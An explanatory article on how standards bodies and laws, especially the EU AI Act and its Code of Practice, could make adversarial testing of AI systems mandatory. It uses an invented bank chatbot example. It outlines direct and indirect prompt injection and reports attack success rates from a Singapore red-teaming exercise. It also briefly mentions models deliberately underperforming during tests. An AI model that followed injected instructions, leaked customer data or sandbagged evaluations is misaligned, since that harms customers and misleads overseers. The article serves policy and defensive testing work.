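# Standards bodies and mandatory red-teaming of AI systems

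## What would it mean to require red-teaming of an AI system?

Red-teaming an AI system, also called adversarial testing, means attacking it, with permission, to find out how it fails. A red team might try to make a chatbot give away private data, help with a crime, or take an action its owner has forbidden. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". Such testing often takes place under controlled conditions, with the developers' help.

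The name comes from Cold War military exercises, in which a red team played the enemy and a blue team the home side. Computer security borrowed it for people who break into a network or a building on the owner's behalf, and AI developers borrowed it from security. According to CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, an essay from a Georgetown University research centre, the meaning narrowed as the term moved into AI. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, thousands of people attacked eight language models by typing prompts. Testing of this kind leaves out theft of the model, tampering with its training data, and every AI system that does not take text. CSET warned regulators that a testing requirement without a shared definition of red-teaming would be wide open to interpretation.

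There is some evidence for that worry. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) summarises a workshop where Hoda Heidari presented her group's comparison of six red-teaming exercises in industry. Some teams consisted of subject experts, others of randomly chosen community members, and some exercises used language models as attackers. Some companies ran one round and others ran several. Some published examples of what went wrong, while others judged their findings too sensitive to publish. All six exercises would satisfy a law that only required developers to red-team their models.

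### One engagement from start to finish

Suppose a bank wants to put a customer-service agent on its website. The agent is a language model that chats with customers and can look up accounts, and it must never reveal one customer's account data to another. The example is invented, but its order of work follows the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), which has 15 steps, from deciding to launch a red team to following up after repairs.

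**Scope.** The bank first has to decide whether the team will attack the language model alone or the model together with its hidden instructions, filters and account-lookup tool. The bank probably rents the model from another company. Japan's AI Safety Institute points out that using a secure, well-tested model from outside does not guarantee that the system around it is secure, so the bank chooses the whole system and records the exact version.

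A **threat model** describes who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do. The bank picks two attackers. One is a logged-in customer who wants a neighbour's balance and has only the chat window, where he can type instructions meant to override the bank's own ("direct prompt injection"). The other never talks to the agent, but hides instructions in a document that the agent will later read ("indirect prompt injection"). The bank leaves another real danger, a dishonest employee with the database password, to a different test.

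**Access.** A black-box team knows nothing about the system's internals, a white-box team knows them well, and a grey-box team knows some of them. Black-box testing is closer to an outsider's position, though Heidari noted that some people consider it too weak for a rigorous evaluation. The bank gives its team the hidden instructions and a copy of the system filled with fictitious customers, so a successful attack harms nobody. The bank and the team also agree on what is off limits and whom to call if real data turns up.

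The team writes 40 attack scenarios and runs each one 25 times, for a total of 1,000 attempts. It repeats them because a language model can give different answers to identical input, so an attack that fails once may work on a later run. The scenarios also have to be about banking. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) uses a banking chatbot as its example of how probes from outside the domain can distort the result.

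Red-team results are usually scored by attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a forbidden result. Somebody has to define that result beforehand. A fictitious customer's full account number clearly counts, but it is less clear whether the last four digits do, or a confirmation that a certain person banks there. Suppose the team settles on a rule, tries 40 scenarios 25 times each, and finds 30 leaks in the 1,000 attempts, a rate of 3%. One scenario leaked 24 times, another 6 times, and the other 38 never. An attacker who happens on the first scenario would succeed almost every time, so the 3% figure, though correct, is not much use without the results for each scenario.

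The team gives the bank its logs and findings, and the bank decides what to change. In ordinary software it would patch the bug, but *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen, 2025) observes that AI systems often contain bugs nobody can patch. The bank therefore leaves the model alone and changes the lookup tool to return only the logged-in user's record. The team then reruns the old attacks and adds new ones, since a fix may block one wording of an attack but not a similar one.

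If the true leak rate were one in 1,000, the second round of 1,000 attempts would still produce no leak about 37% of the time. That figure applies only if real attackers try the same things as the team, which they won't. Japan's AI Safety Institute gives the same warning about its own method. A red team has limited time and money, and if all its attacks fail, that does not mean everyone else's will.

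Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran an exercise of roughly this kind in January 2026. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), more than 80 red teamers from 14 countries had three hours to extract secret strings from seven simulated applications, first in English and then in a regional language. The rules prohibited brute force and denial-of-service attacks. Each person had a different secret to find, which prevented sharing, and scoring was simple because a submitted string either matched or didn't. Attacks that exploit the way a model splits text into small units succeeded in 21.59% of attempts in English and 52.54% in the regional languages. Attacks that used politeness and social authority succeeded more often in English (37.56%) than in the regional languages (26.26%). Identical prompts leaked data on some runs and were refused on others. The organisers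 had planted the secrets in small applications running on two fairly modest open models, so I would not apply the percentages to a real bank. The gap between languages is more useful, because it shows that a bank that serves customers in Malay but tests only in English has left a good deal untested.

### Benchmarks, penetration tests and audits

A benchmark gives every system the same fixed tasks and scoring rule, while a red team changes its approach according to what it sees. Automated attack tools have made the distinction less clear because they send thousands of stored prompts and return a percentage, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) treats this as one source of the confusion over what "red-teaming" covers. Other tests involve no attacker. Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) gave agents 12 realistic tasks, including customer support, in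 which the simulated users made only innocent requests, since an agent can leak data without provocation. If a bank's agent mentions a neighbour's balance to an honest customer, this kind of evaluation is likely to catch it, while a red team focused on clever attacks might miss it.

A penetration test looks for a way into the bank's software and networks, such as an outdated server or a weak password. Sinha and colleagues regard AI red-teaming as a specialised branch of the same field and want AI teams to adopt its formal rules of engagement, but CSET reports that some experts find prompt attacks closer to stress-testing than to a break-in. Either way, the bank needs both kinds of test, because its website could pass a penetration test while the agent reads out account numbers to anyone who claims to be the branch manager.

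An audit of management examines the organisation, checking whether the bank has a testing policy, a person responsible for it, and records showing that somebody acted on the findings. An auditor can do this without sending the agent any messages.

### Standards bodies and how they work

A standards body is an organisation that writes technical standards by consensus among the interested parties. The two that matter most for AI are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which have a joint committee on AI. Their members are national bodies, such as DIN in Germany. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC also have national members, while ETSI, the European telecommunications institute, admits companies and other organisations directly. Professional associations such as the IEEE also publish standards. None of these bodies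 can legislate, so their standards are voluntary until a law, a regulator or a contract makes them binding.

The first part of the Geneva bodies' Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026) sets out who takes part in their work. A national body joins a committee either as a participating member, which has a duty to vote, or as an observer, which can attend and comment. Working groups of experts draft the standards. National bodies nominate most of these experts, who act in a personal capacity rather than for their country. Outside non-profit organisations with "liaison" status can contribute and comment but not vote. SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems* reported that more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts were expected at one plenary of the AI committee. Each country usually has a mirror group at home. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* listing, for example,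 assigns the international red-teaming project to a German committee on trustworthiness.

A draft moves through these stages:

1. A national body or another entitled party proposes the work. Two-thirds of the participating members voting must agree, and at least four or five of them (depending on the committee's size) must commit experts.
2. A working group writes a draft, and the committee comments on it until the chair judges that there is consensus. Consensus does not require unanimity, and even sustained opposition is no veto.
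3. All national bodies vote on the "enquiry draft" over 12 weeks.
4. If technical changes follow, they normally vote again, for six weeks, on a final draft. After that the text can only be approved or rejected as it stands.

In the last two stages, a draft passes only if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. If 30 participating members vote and nobody else does, the draft needs 23 votes in favour, because 20 would meet the first condition but fail the second. A project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months is cancelled automatically, though a full standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. When a committee cannot settle the technical questions in time, it may instead publish a technical specification, a document for subjects on which there is not yet enough agreement or experience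 for a full standard.

### What a standard can demand

In ISO's drafting guidance, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A bank that ignores a "should" can still claim to conform to the standard, but one that ignores a "shall" cannot. The scope of ISO/IEC's red-teaming project, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, offers "guidance", which corresponds to "should". Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing in the newsletter of a German commission on workplace safety and standardisation, caution that a judge or a contractual partner may still expect a company to have known and followed the non-binding content.

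Standards also differ in what they are about, and for the bank's agent the three main kinds might read as follows.

| Kind of standard | A clause for the bank's agent |
|---|---|
| Process | The bank shall plan, carry out and record adversarial testing before release. |
| Test method | The tester shall run each scenario 25 times and count every full account number as a leak. |
| Performance | The agent shall leak in no more than one attempt in 1,000. |

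Existing work on AI testing sits mostly near the top of that table. For example, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) applies an older series of software-testing standards to AI and helps testers choose practices and techniques according to risk, but it does not set a pass mark. A test method is more demanding to write. ISO/IEC's drafting rules (2021) list the elements it may need, including reagents and materials, apparatus, and a test report. A chemist knows what to put under each heading. For a chat agent, the counterparts would be something like the model version, the settings, the set of attacks and the scoring rule, and several of these change from month to month.

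### Four roles, and three meanings of "mandatory"

Any binding scheme involves four jobs. A standards body, a ministry or a regulator could write the requirement. The bank's own staff, a hired firm or a public institute could do the testing. Someone must also accredit the tester, formally recognising its competence and impartiality, and someone must enforce the requirement by blocking the launch, imposing a fine or cancelling a contract. One organisation can hold more than one of these jobs, which is most obviously a concern when a bank tests itself. In 2024 Andrew Eichen, a lawyer writing for IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, described how governments could divide the work. Officials would list the outcomes they fear most, and independent testers would examine each system for them, with no numerical threshold. He also called for accreditation, so that red-teaming could earn the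 credibility of other external audits.

"Mandatory" can then mean three quite different things.

The weakest requirement is a **duty to test**. The bank must red-team its agent before launch, and the enforcer checks only that it did so. Two employees testing for an afternoon would satisfy this duty. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) records the concern that red-teaming is sometimes more a performance than a way of reducing risk, and a duty to test does little to prevent that. It does at least make someone look for problems, and it leaves a record that a court can request later.

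Under a **duty to use a given procedure**, the bank must also follow a written method that sets rules for scenarios, repetitions, scoring and perhaps the tester's qualifications. This lets an enforcer spot missing steps and makes different banks' results easier to compare. But the bank could still launch after following every step, finding the 3% leak rate and filing the report.

Only a **duty to pass** closes that gap, and it requires a numerical pass mark. That number is meaningful only for a given scoring rule and choice of attacks, so whoever sets it has to fix those too. IMDA's results illustrate how unsettled this is. For one family of attacks, the report describes the English-language applications as consistently putting their safety guardrails first, but lists a success rate of 46.28%. The exercise had no pass mark, so it gives no basis for judging whether 46% is good or bad. A pass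 mark also changes the tester's position, because an unwelcome finding can now prevent a product launch, which gives the client a reason to look for a more lenient tester.

As a middle option, the law could prescribe the procedure, require the bank to send the report to its regulator, and let the regulator decide whether 3% is tolerable for this agent at this bank. This avoids setting a universal threshold in a standard, but the regulator then needs staff who can interpret a red-team report and are prepared to say no.

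## How does a voluntary standard become binding?

Any force that ISO and IEC standards acquire comes from a legislature, a customer, an insurer or a judge, each with different powers. The two bodies have no inspectors and cannot fine anyone. They also have no treaty like the one that requires member states of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, to apply its standards or formally opt out.

Suppose an international standard contains the clause "The provider shall carry out adversarial testing before release," and the bank in the earlier example now buys its customer-service agent ready-made from a software company, the provider. On the day the standard is published, the provider can ignore the clause and lose only the right to claim that it conforms to the standard.

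### Naming the standard in a law

The most direct route is incorporation by reference. A lawmaker names the standard in a law or regulation instead of copying the text, and compliance becomes a legal duty. ISO and IEC (2007) wrote a guide to convince regulators of the benefits of this approach. In the United States, a 1995 act requires federal agencies to use consensus standards, where practical, rather than write their own.

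If a legislature incorporated the clause into law, a regulator could act against the provider for failing to test, even if the agent had never leaked anything. The law would set the sanction, typically a fine or a ban on sales.

The EU's tobacco directive requires laboratories to use test methods set by ISO, a private body. It limits the smoke from one cigarette to 10 mg of tar, 1 mg of nicotine and 10 mg of carbon monoxide, and names the ISO standards for measuring them. The EU Court of Justice ruled on this provision in 2022. According to the court's press release, reprinted in Debrecen Sun's *Filter cigarettes*, the directive refers to the ISO standards "in mandatory terms" and mentions no other method.

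That test is known to understate emissions, because smoking machines leave the tiny ventilation holes in the filter open, while smokers cover some of them with their lips and fingers. TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?*, an article on a Dutch campaign site, puts actual emissions at two to three times the measured level. In 2018 a Dutch foundation against youth smoking asked the national product-safety authority to make sure that cigarettes on sale kept to the limits, and the dispute went through the Dutch courts to the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to the court's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), a press release on the April 2026 judgment, the foundation could not rely on any other method to get cigarettes withdrawn, because all parties had in fact had access to the ISO standards.

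The same thing could happen with AI. If a law set a maximum leak rate for agents and tied it to an ISO list of attacks, a researcher who discovered a new attack that worked every time might be unable to use it to prove that an agent was over the limit.

Lawmakers also have to choose which edition of a standard to name. US federal regulations incorporate one particular edition, and a newer one has no legal force until the agency amends its rule, which can be slow. Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues (2023) report in *Repurposing the Wheel* that the US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, has a seven-stage rulemaking process that can take 10 to 12 years, even though it relies on consensus bodies for much of the content. An AI rule need not take that long, but a list of attacks would be out of date in a fraction of that time. Lawmakers can instead name "the latest edition", which keeps the rule current,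 but then a private committee changes the law each time it votes to revise the standard, and some constitutions do not allow that.

Our clause would stay current under either choice because it doesn't specify any attacks, number of attempts or scoring rule.

### Europe's presumption of conformity

EU product law usually works less directly. The law itself sets out broad requirements, and a standard offers one optional way of meeting them. The steps are these:

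1. The European Commission sends CEN, CENELEC or ETSI a standardisation request, which sets the content and a deadline. The standards body may decline.
2. The body's experts draft the standard, and its members vote on it.
3. The Commission checks the result against its request.
4. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Publication by the standards body alone does not have this legal effect.
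5. A provider that follows the cited standard then enjoys a presumption of conformity. Authorities must take its product to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers, until someone shows otherwise.

A provider that ignores the standard breaks no law by doing so, but it has to prove in some other way that it meets the requirements. For our clause, that means a market-surveillance authority could not punish the provider merely for skipping the test. It could act if the agent failed the underlying legal requirement, by ordering repairs, taking the agent off the market or imposing a fine. (The AI Act's duty of adversarial testing for the most capable general models is one requirement that a standard could fill in this way.)

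The presumption of conformity makes a weak red-teaming clause riskier than it appears. A provider could arguably satisfy the clause with an afternoon of token attacks, and if the Commission cited the clause as it stands, the burden of proof would then shift to the authority. The Commission checks standards before citing them to prevent this. A member state or the European Parliament can also formally object to a standard, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

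The process takes time. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, entered into force in December 2024, and the first European standard to support it was published at least eleven months later (European Commission, *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*). If no suitable standard arrives, several recent laws, including the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, let the Commission issue its own technical rules, called "common specifications", which carry the same presumption (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), recommends keeping this power for well-defined exceptional cases and strengthening the safeguards for transparency in drafting.

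In October 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the 2012 regulation on European standardisation. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the changes would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four and clarify when common specifications may be used. Four years is still longer than most AI models stay on sale. Parliament and the Council have yet to examine the proposal.

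### Crushed rock in Dublin

*Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), by a policy analyst at the open-source association OpenForum Europe, lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards among the reasons for the reform. Much of that uncertainty goes back to a youth centre in Ballymun, a Dublin suburb.

The builder, James Elliott Construction, had bought crushed rock from Irish Asphalt to lay under the floors. The floors and ceilings then cracked, making the building unusable, and the repairs cost the builder €1.5 million. The rock contained pyrite, a sulphur mineral, and tests on rock removed from the building showed that it did not meet the Irish version of a European harmonised standard, in particular its sulphur requirements. The Irish High Court held that the supplier had broken its contract. On appeal, the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court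 of Justice of the European Union what legal status the European standard had.

In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal "forms part of EU law", although a private body wrote it and manufacturers may prove compliance by other means. The judges pointed to the Commission's control over the process. In this case, the Commission had demanded a work programme within three months and annual progress reports, and had kept the right to check the final drafts. It had also told the drafters to refer, in general, to only one test method for each characteristic. That instruction is reasonable for measuring sulphur but would be difficult to follow for red-teaming, where two competent teams may well find different flaws.

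The other half limits the effect. The presumption of conformity exists to let products circulate freely in the EU, so it does not decide whether a seller has kept a contract. The Irish courts did not have to presume that the rock was fit for its purpose, or limit themselves to the standard's test methods or to tests done at delivery.

Lawyers disagree about how broadly to read the phrase "part of EU law". Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, reads the judgment as opening the way for European judges to become more involved in technical standardisation. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) argues that the judgment concerns only the Court's power to answer questions from national courts. This narrower reading became harder to defend in 2024, when the Court relied on the same phrase in a different kind of dispute, over the public's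 right to see documents.

### Contracts and public buyers

Irish Asphalt lost because of a contract, and the bank could likewise write the clause into its purchase agreement. The provider would then have to do the testing. If it didn't, the bank could withhold payment, claim damages or, for a serious breach, end the contract. Under most legal systems, though, a bank customer whose balance had leaked could not sue on that contract, because she is not a party to it.

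The Dublin case also bears on how the bank could prove a breach. A judge who is free to consider later tests could look at a red-team exercise carried out a year after delivery. But the provider may have updated its agent many times by then, whereas the rock under the youth centre had not changed since Irish Asphalt delivered it. The bank would therefore be wise to require the provider to keep a working copy of each version and its test logs.

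Governments are the largest customers of all, and a ministry can make the clause a condition of bidding without passing a law. The US government does something similar for cloud services through FedRAMP, a programme that checks their security before federal agencies use them. A false promise to a public buyer can also cost a company more than breaking a private contract. Under the US False Claims Act, a company that knowingly misstates its compliance to get paid risks triple damages, and an employee who knows the truth can bring the case on the government's behalf. The rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million in 2022 to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements in federal contracts.

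Procurement requirements bind only those who want to sell to the government. The ministry's clause doesn't affect a provider of banking software with no public-sector customers, unless the provider finds it simpler to test every product the same way.

### Insurers and injured customers

An insurer could make the clause a condition of the provider's liability policy. The insurer would not need inspectors, because it can wait for a claim and then ask for the test report. If the provider has no report, the insurer may refuse to pay or cancel the policy. In a similar cyber insurance case in 2022, Travelers asked a US court to cancel the policy of an electronics manufacturer that had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, a login check that requires more than a password. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation.

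This threat is much weaker against a company rich enough to pay for its own losses than against a small provider. Some countries also limit when insurers can refuse to pay. In the United Kingdom, an insurer generally cannot refuse a claim over a broken condition if the breach could not have made the actual loss more likely. If a provider never tested its agent and then lost its data centre to a flood, the insurer would still have to pay.

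In many countries, a customer whose data was leaked can sue the AI provider for damages in negligence, even without a contract between them. She has to show that the provider did not take reasonable care. A published standard is useful evidence of what careful companies do, even if no lawmaker has adopted it.

Such evidence is rarely conclusive in either direction. The classic American case concerns two tugs that lost their barges in a gale off the coast of New Jersey in 1928. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the owner was still held liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote, "Courts must in the end say what is required." A provider could follow our clause exactly and still lose if the court thought an afternoon of testing was too little for an agent with access to bank accounts. A provider that had never heard of the standard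 might win if it had taken equally good precautions of another kind.

The customer may find causation harder to prove. She has to persuade the court that proper testing would probably have found the flaw and led to a repair. If her data leaked through an attack that nobody had thought of, a missing test report does not help her much.

### What world trade law adds

The routes described so far work inside one legal system, but the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) pushes many governments towards the same standards at once. It separates compulsory technical regulations from voluntary standards. The International Trade Centre's *International standards* explains that the agreement responds to a concern that differing national rules can be a disguised way to protect domestic industry.

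If a state needs a technical regulation and a relevant international standard exists or is about to be completed, Article 2.4 requires the state to use the standard, or the relevant parts of it, as a basis for the regulation. This requirement does not apply if the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate means of achieving a legitimate objective, for instance because of climate, geography or fundamental technological problems.

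Article 2.5 adds an incentive to follow international standards. If a regulation pursues one of the objectives named in the agreement, such as safety or national security, and accords with the relevant international standard, it is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though this presumption can be rebutted. The same article requires a state to justify its regulation if another member asks. The trade lawyer Charnovitz (2002) sorted the WTO's provisions on international standards into categories that include "requirement" and "deference", and the two articles seem to fit those labels well.

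A dispute over tinned sardines showed that Article 2.4 can be enforced. The EU reserved the name "sardines" for one European species, while an international food standard allowed related species to carry the name with a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines". Peru, which exports a Pacific species, complained and won in 2002. The WTO's appeal judges held that a regulation cannot be based on a standard it contradicts, but also that Peru had to prove the standard was effective and appropriate.

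Suppose a country required adversarial testing by a method of its own that only domestic laboratories could perform, while ISO and IEC had a standard on the subject. Another state could challenge the requirement even if the international standard only offered guidance, because the TBT agreement's definition of a standard includes guidelines. The defending country could answer, more plausibly than in the sardines dispute, that the international standard was ineffective, for example because it omitted the attacks that criminals were using.

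Only states can bring these cases, and only against other states, so world trade law would never compel the provider to test anything. A state that loses and does not comply can face retaliatory tariffs, but that threat has weakened since December 2019, when the WTO's Appellate Body ran out of members to hear appeals. The TBT agreement covers goods, and an agent that the bank reaches over the internet may count as a service, for which the WTO's services agreement has a milder rule about taking international standards into account. Government purchasing also falls outside the TBT agreement, so Article 2.4 does not apply to a ministry that puts the clause in its own tenders.

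### Who may read a standard that has become law

Standards bodies earn part of their income by selling their documents, which becomes a problem once people have to obey them. Public.Resource.Org, a Californian non-profit that puts legal texts online, and Right to Know, an Irish association, asked the European Commission for access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned the refusal. The judges found an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards because harmonised standards form part of EU law. Kanevskaia calls the judgment a landmark in *Is it really all about the money?*

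The judgment did not abolish copyright in standards. Euronews (2024) quoted the European standards bodies as saying that it left their copyright unquestioned, while the applicants' lawyers expected "a full reset of the European Standardisation System". So far, events have been closer to the standards bodies' reading. IBF Solutions, which makes compliance software, reports in *New ruling in the case of 'Free access to harmonised standards'* (2026) that the national bodies set up platforms where people can access the texts.

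ISO and IEC have more to lose, because many European standards reproduce theirs. In December 2024 they sued the Commission. *Case T-631/24* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists their complaints, including that the Commission failed to consult them and never assessed whether the public interest in disclosure extends to international standards.

In April 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026) that access to the ISO standards named in the tobacco directive must be "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory". The Court added that the EU must bear the cost. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment and stressed that it leaves copyright untouched. The Commission's October proposal would write free access into legislation, through dedicated repositories.

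American courts have reached a similar result through copyright law. Three standards publishers sued Public.Resource.Org for posting standards that federal and state rules incorporate by reference, arguing that free copies would destroy the sales that pay for drafting. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington held that the non-commercial posting was fair use, noting that the publishers had produced little evidence of lost sales after years of free copies online. The court did not decide whether a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law. Another federal appeals court had gone further in 2002, in a case about a Texan who posted the model building codes that two small towns had adopted. It held that the codes were in the public domain as the law of those towns. Federal rules still require only that incorporated material be "reasonably available" to the people it affects, not that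 it be free.

Whether the bank's customers have a right to read our clause depends on how it became binding. If the Commission cited the standard or a directive named it, they could read it without paying. If it bound the provider only through a purchase contract or an insurance policy, these rulings would give them no such right, and they might have to buy a copy to find out what the provider had promised.

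Legal status also changes who ultimately decides what a standard means. The committee that wrote "before release" may have been thinking of a product launch. Once the standard is part of EU law, a national court can ask the EU Court of Justice whether each monthly update counts as a release, and the answer will apply in all 27 member states, whatever the committee intended.

Free access to standards creates a problem for red-teaming, because a published list of attacks shows criminals which ones the provider has prepared for and lets the provider train its agent to refuse exactly those. Publishing the sulphur limit for crushed rock creates no such problem, because it does not change the rock. The drafters could move the attacks into a confidential annex, but then the people bound by the test could not read it, and after the cigarette judgment it is doubtful that the annex could be enforced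 against them under EU law.

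## Which governments now require adversarial testing of AI?

The clearest requirement is in the European Union, where the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't. China sets numerical pass marks for public chatbots, but its test uses prepared questions rather than attackers who adapt. South Korea requires developers of very large models to assess their risks but doesn't specify adversarial testing. California requires developers of such models to publish how they test, and New York will do so from January 2027. The US federal government has only voluntary arrangements.

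None of these rules, except perhaps China's, would require the bank in the earlier example to red-team its customer-service agent. Most of them apply to companies that train large models and focus on dangers such as biological weapons. A leaked account balance falls under data-protection and banking law.

### Article 55 of the EU's AI Act

Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate those models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". As part of the evaluation, providers must conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. The Act uses that term only for large-scale harms that come with the most advanced models, for example to public health, public security or fundamental rights.

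The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Renting such a model does not make the bank its provider. Even if the bank retrained the model on its own data, the Commission's 2025 guidelines would treat the bank as a provider only if the retraining took more than about a third of the computing power used in the original training.

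A developer cannot avoid the duty by keeping a powerful model for its own use. The European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

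Article 55 doesn't specify how many attacks to run or what counts as a pass, and it doesn't require an outside tester. The Act's preamble mentions testing before the model first goes on the market, by internal or independent teams "as appropriate", so the Act itself lets a company's own staff do the testing.

The phrase "standardised protocols" also caused a problem, because no harmonised standard for these models existed when the duty began to apply. Until one is published, Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate that they comply.

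### What the Code of Practice adds

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can cite the Code when the Commission asks how they comply, while other providers have to show that their own methods are adequate. The Code does not give the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the part that covers testing, and Meta refused to sign.

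A provider that follows this chapter goes through roughly these steps:

1. It writes a framework that sets levels of risk and says which levels it will accept.
2. It identifies the risks of the particular model. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.
3. It evaluates the model for each risk. Red-teaming is one of the methods that the Code suggests, along with benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much the model helps a human with a dangerous task. The provider must also do some open-ended testing to look for behaviour that nobody expected.
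4. It compares the results with its own acceptance criteria and goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.
5. It sends a report to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. The report includes at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials see some raw material as well as the provider's summary.

The provider writes the acceptance criteria, so it sets its own pass mark in step 4. The AI Office can object if the mark is too lenient, but the Code contains no figure that would resolve the dispute.

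Appendix 3 of the chapter sets quality standards for the evaluations. The results must reflect the model rather than a flaw in the test, be informative about conditions outside the laboratory, and be reproducible by others. Testers must try as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would, and must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms during the test. Where the provider relies on safeguards, testers must check whether someone could get around them.

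The appendix describes suitable testers in unusual detail. They might have a relevant doctorate or equivalent research experience, have developed a widely used evaluation method, or have worked for three years in a field close to the risk. The provider must give them enough time and computing power, and suitable access to the model, which can mean a version with most of its safeguards removed. If a model refuses every question about pathogens, testers learn that the refusals work but not what information the model could provide without them, and someone who stole the model could remove the refusals.

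Signatories must supplement their own tests with **independent evaluation** by qualified outsiders, except in two cases. The first is when the model is about as safe as one the provider has already assessed. The second is when the provider looks early for an evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody suitable. The provider must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models, proper information security and an agreement to protect trade secrets. The provider may not store or analyse their test inputs without permission, which makes it harder to train the model on them.

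The second exception is understandable, because few organisations can test whether a frontier model would help with, for example, biological weapons. But it weakens the rule when evaluators are scarce, and it lets the provider judge whether candidate evaluators are good enough.

The Code therefore comes fairly close to requiring a given procedure, but it lets the tester choose the attacks, and the AI Office has to judge whether the tester chose well.

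### How the Commission can check, and what it can do

Under Articles 91 and 92 of the Act, the Commission can demand documents from the provider and, if those are not enough to establish whether the provider complies, evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and require the provider to give them access through the interface that customers use or by other technical means, including source code.

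If the Commission finds a serious problem, it can tell the provider to reduce the risk, restrict access to the model, or withdraw it from the European market. The Commission can also fine a provider for breaking the testing duty, withholding documents, or refusing access for an evaluation. Fines can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duty itself, so during that year a provider that skipped its testing was breaking the law without risking a fine. The Commission could now easily act against a provider that has done no adversarial testing. A case about poor testing would be much harder, because the Commission would have to show that the work fell short of the "state of the art" in a field whose methods change every few months, and the provider could contest this in the EU's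 courts.

### What the 2026 amendment postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which lawyers call the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment delayed parts of the Act but not the testing duty. Pearce, a lawyer at K&L Gates, lists the provisions on general-purpose AI among those that remain on schedule.

The delay applies to high-risk systems, a separate category that depends on what a system is for rather than how capable it is. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring. The rules for these now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. For systems built into products that already need safety approval, such as lifts and toys, the rules apply from August 2028. According to the information page *Digital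 Omnibus on AI*, the two delays are 16 and 12 months, and the amendment rolled back nothing already in force.

The Commission originally wanted the start date for the high-risk rules to depend on when supporting material such as standards, which were running late, was ready. The law firm A&O Shearman's briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the final text sets fixed dates instead. The rules will therefore begin on those dates whether or not the standards bodies have finished, unless the EU amends the Act again.

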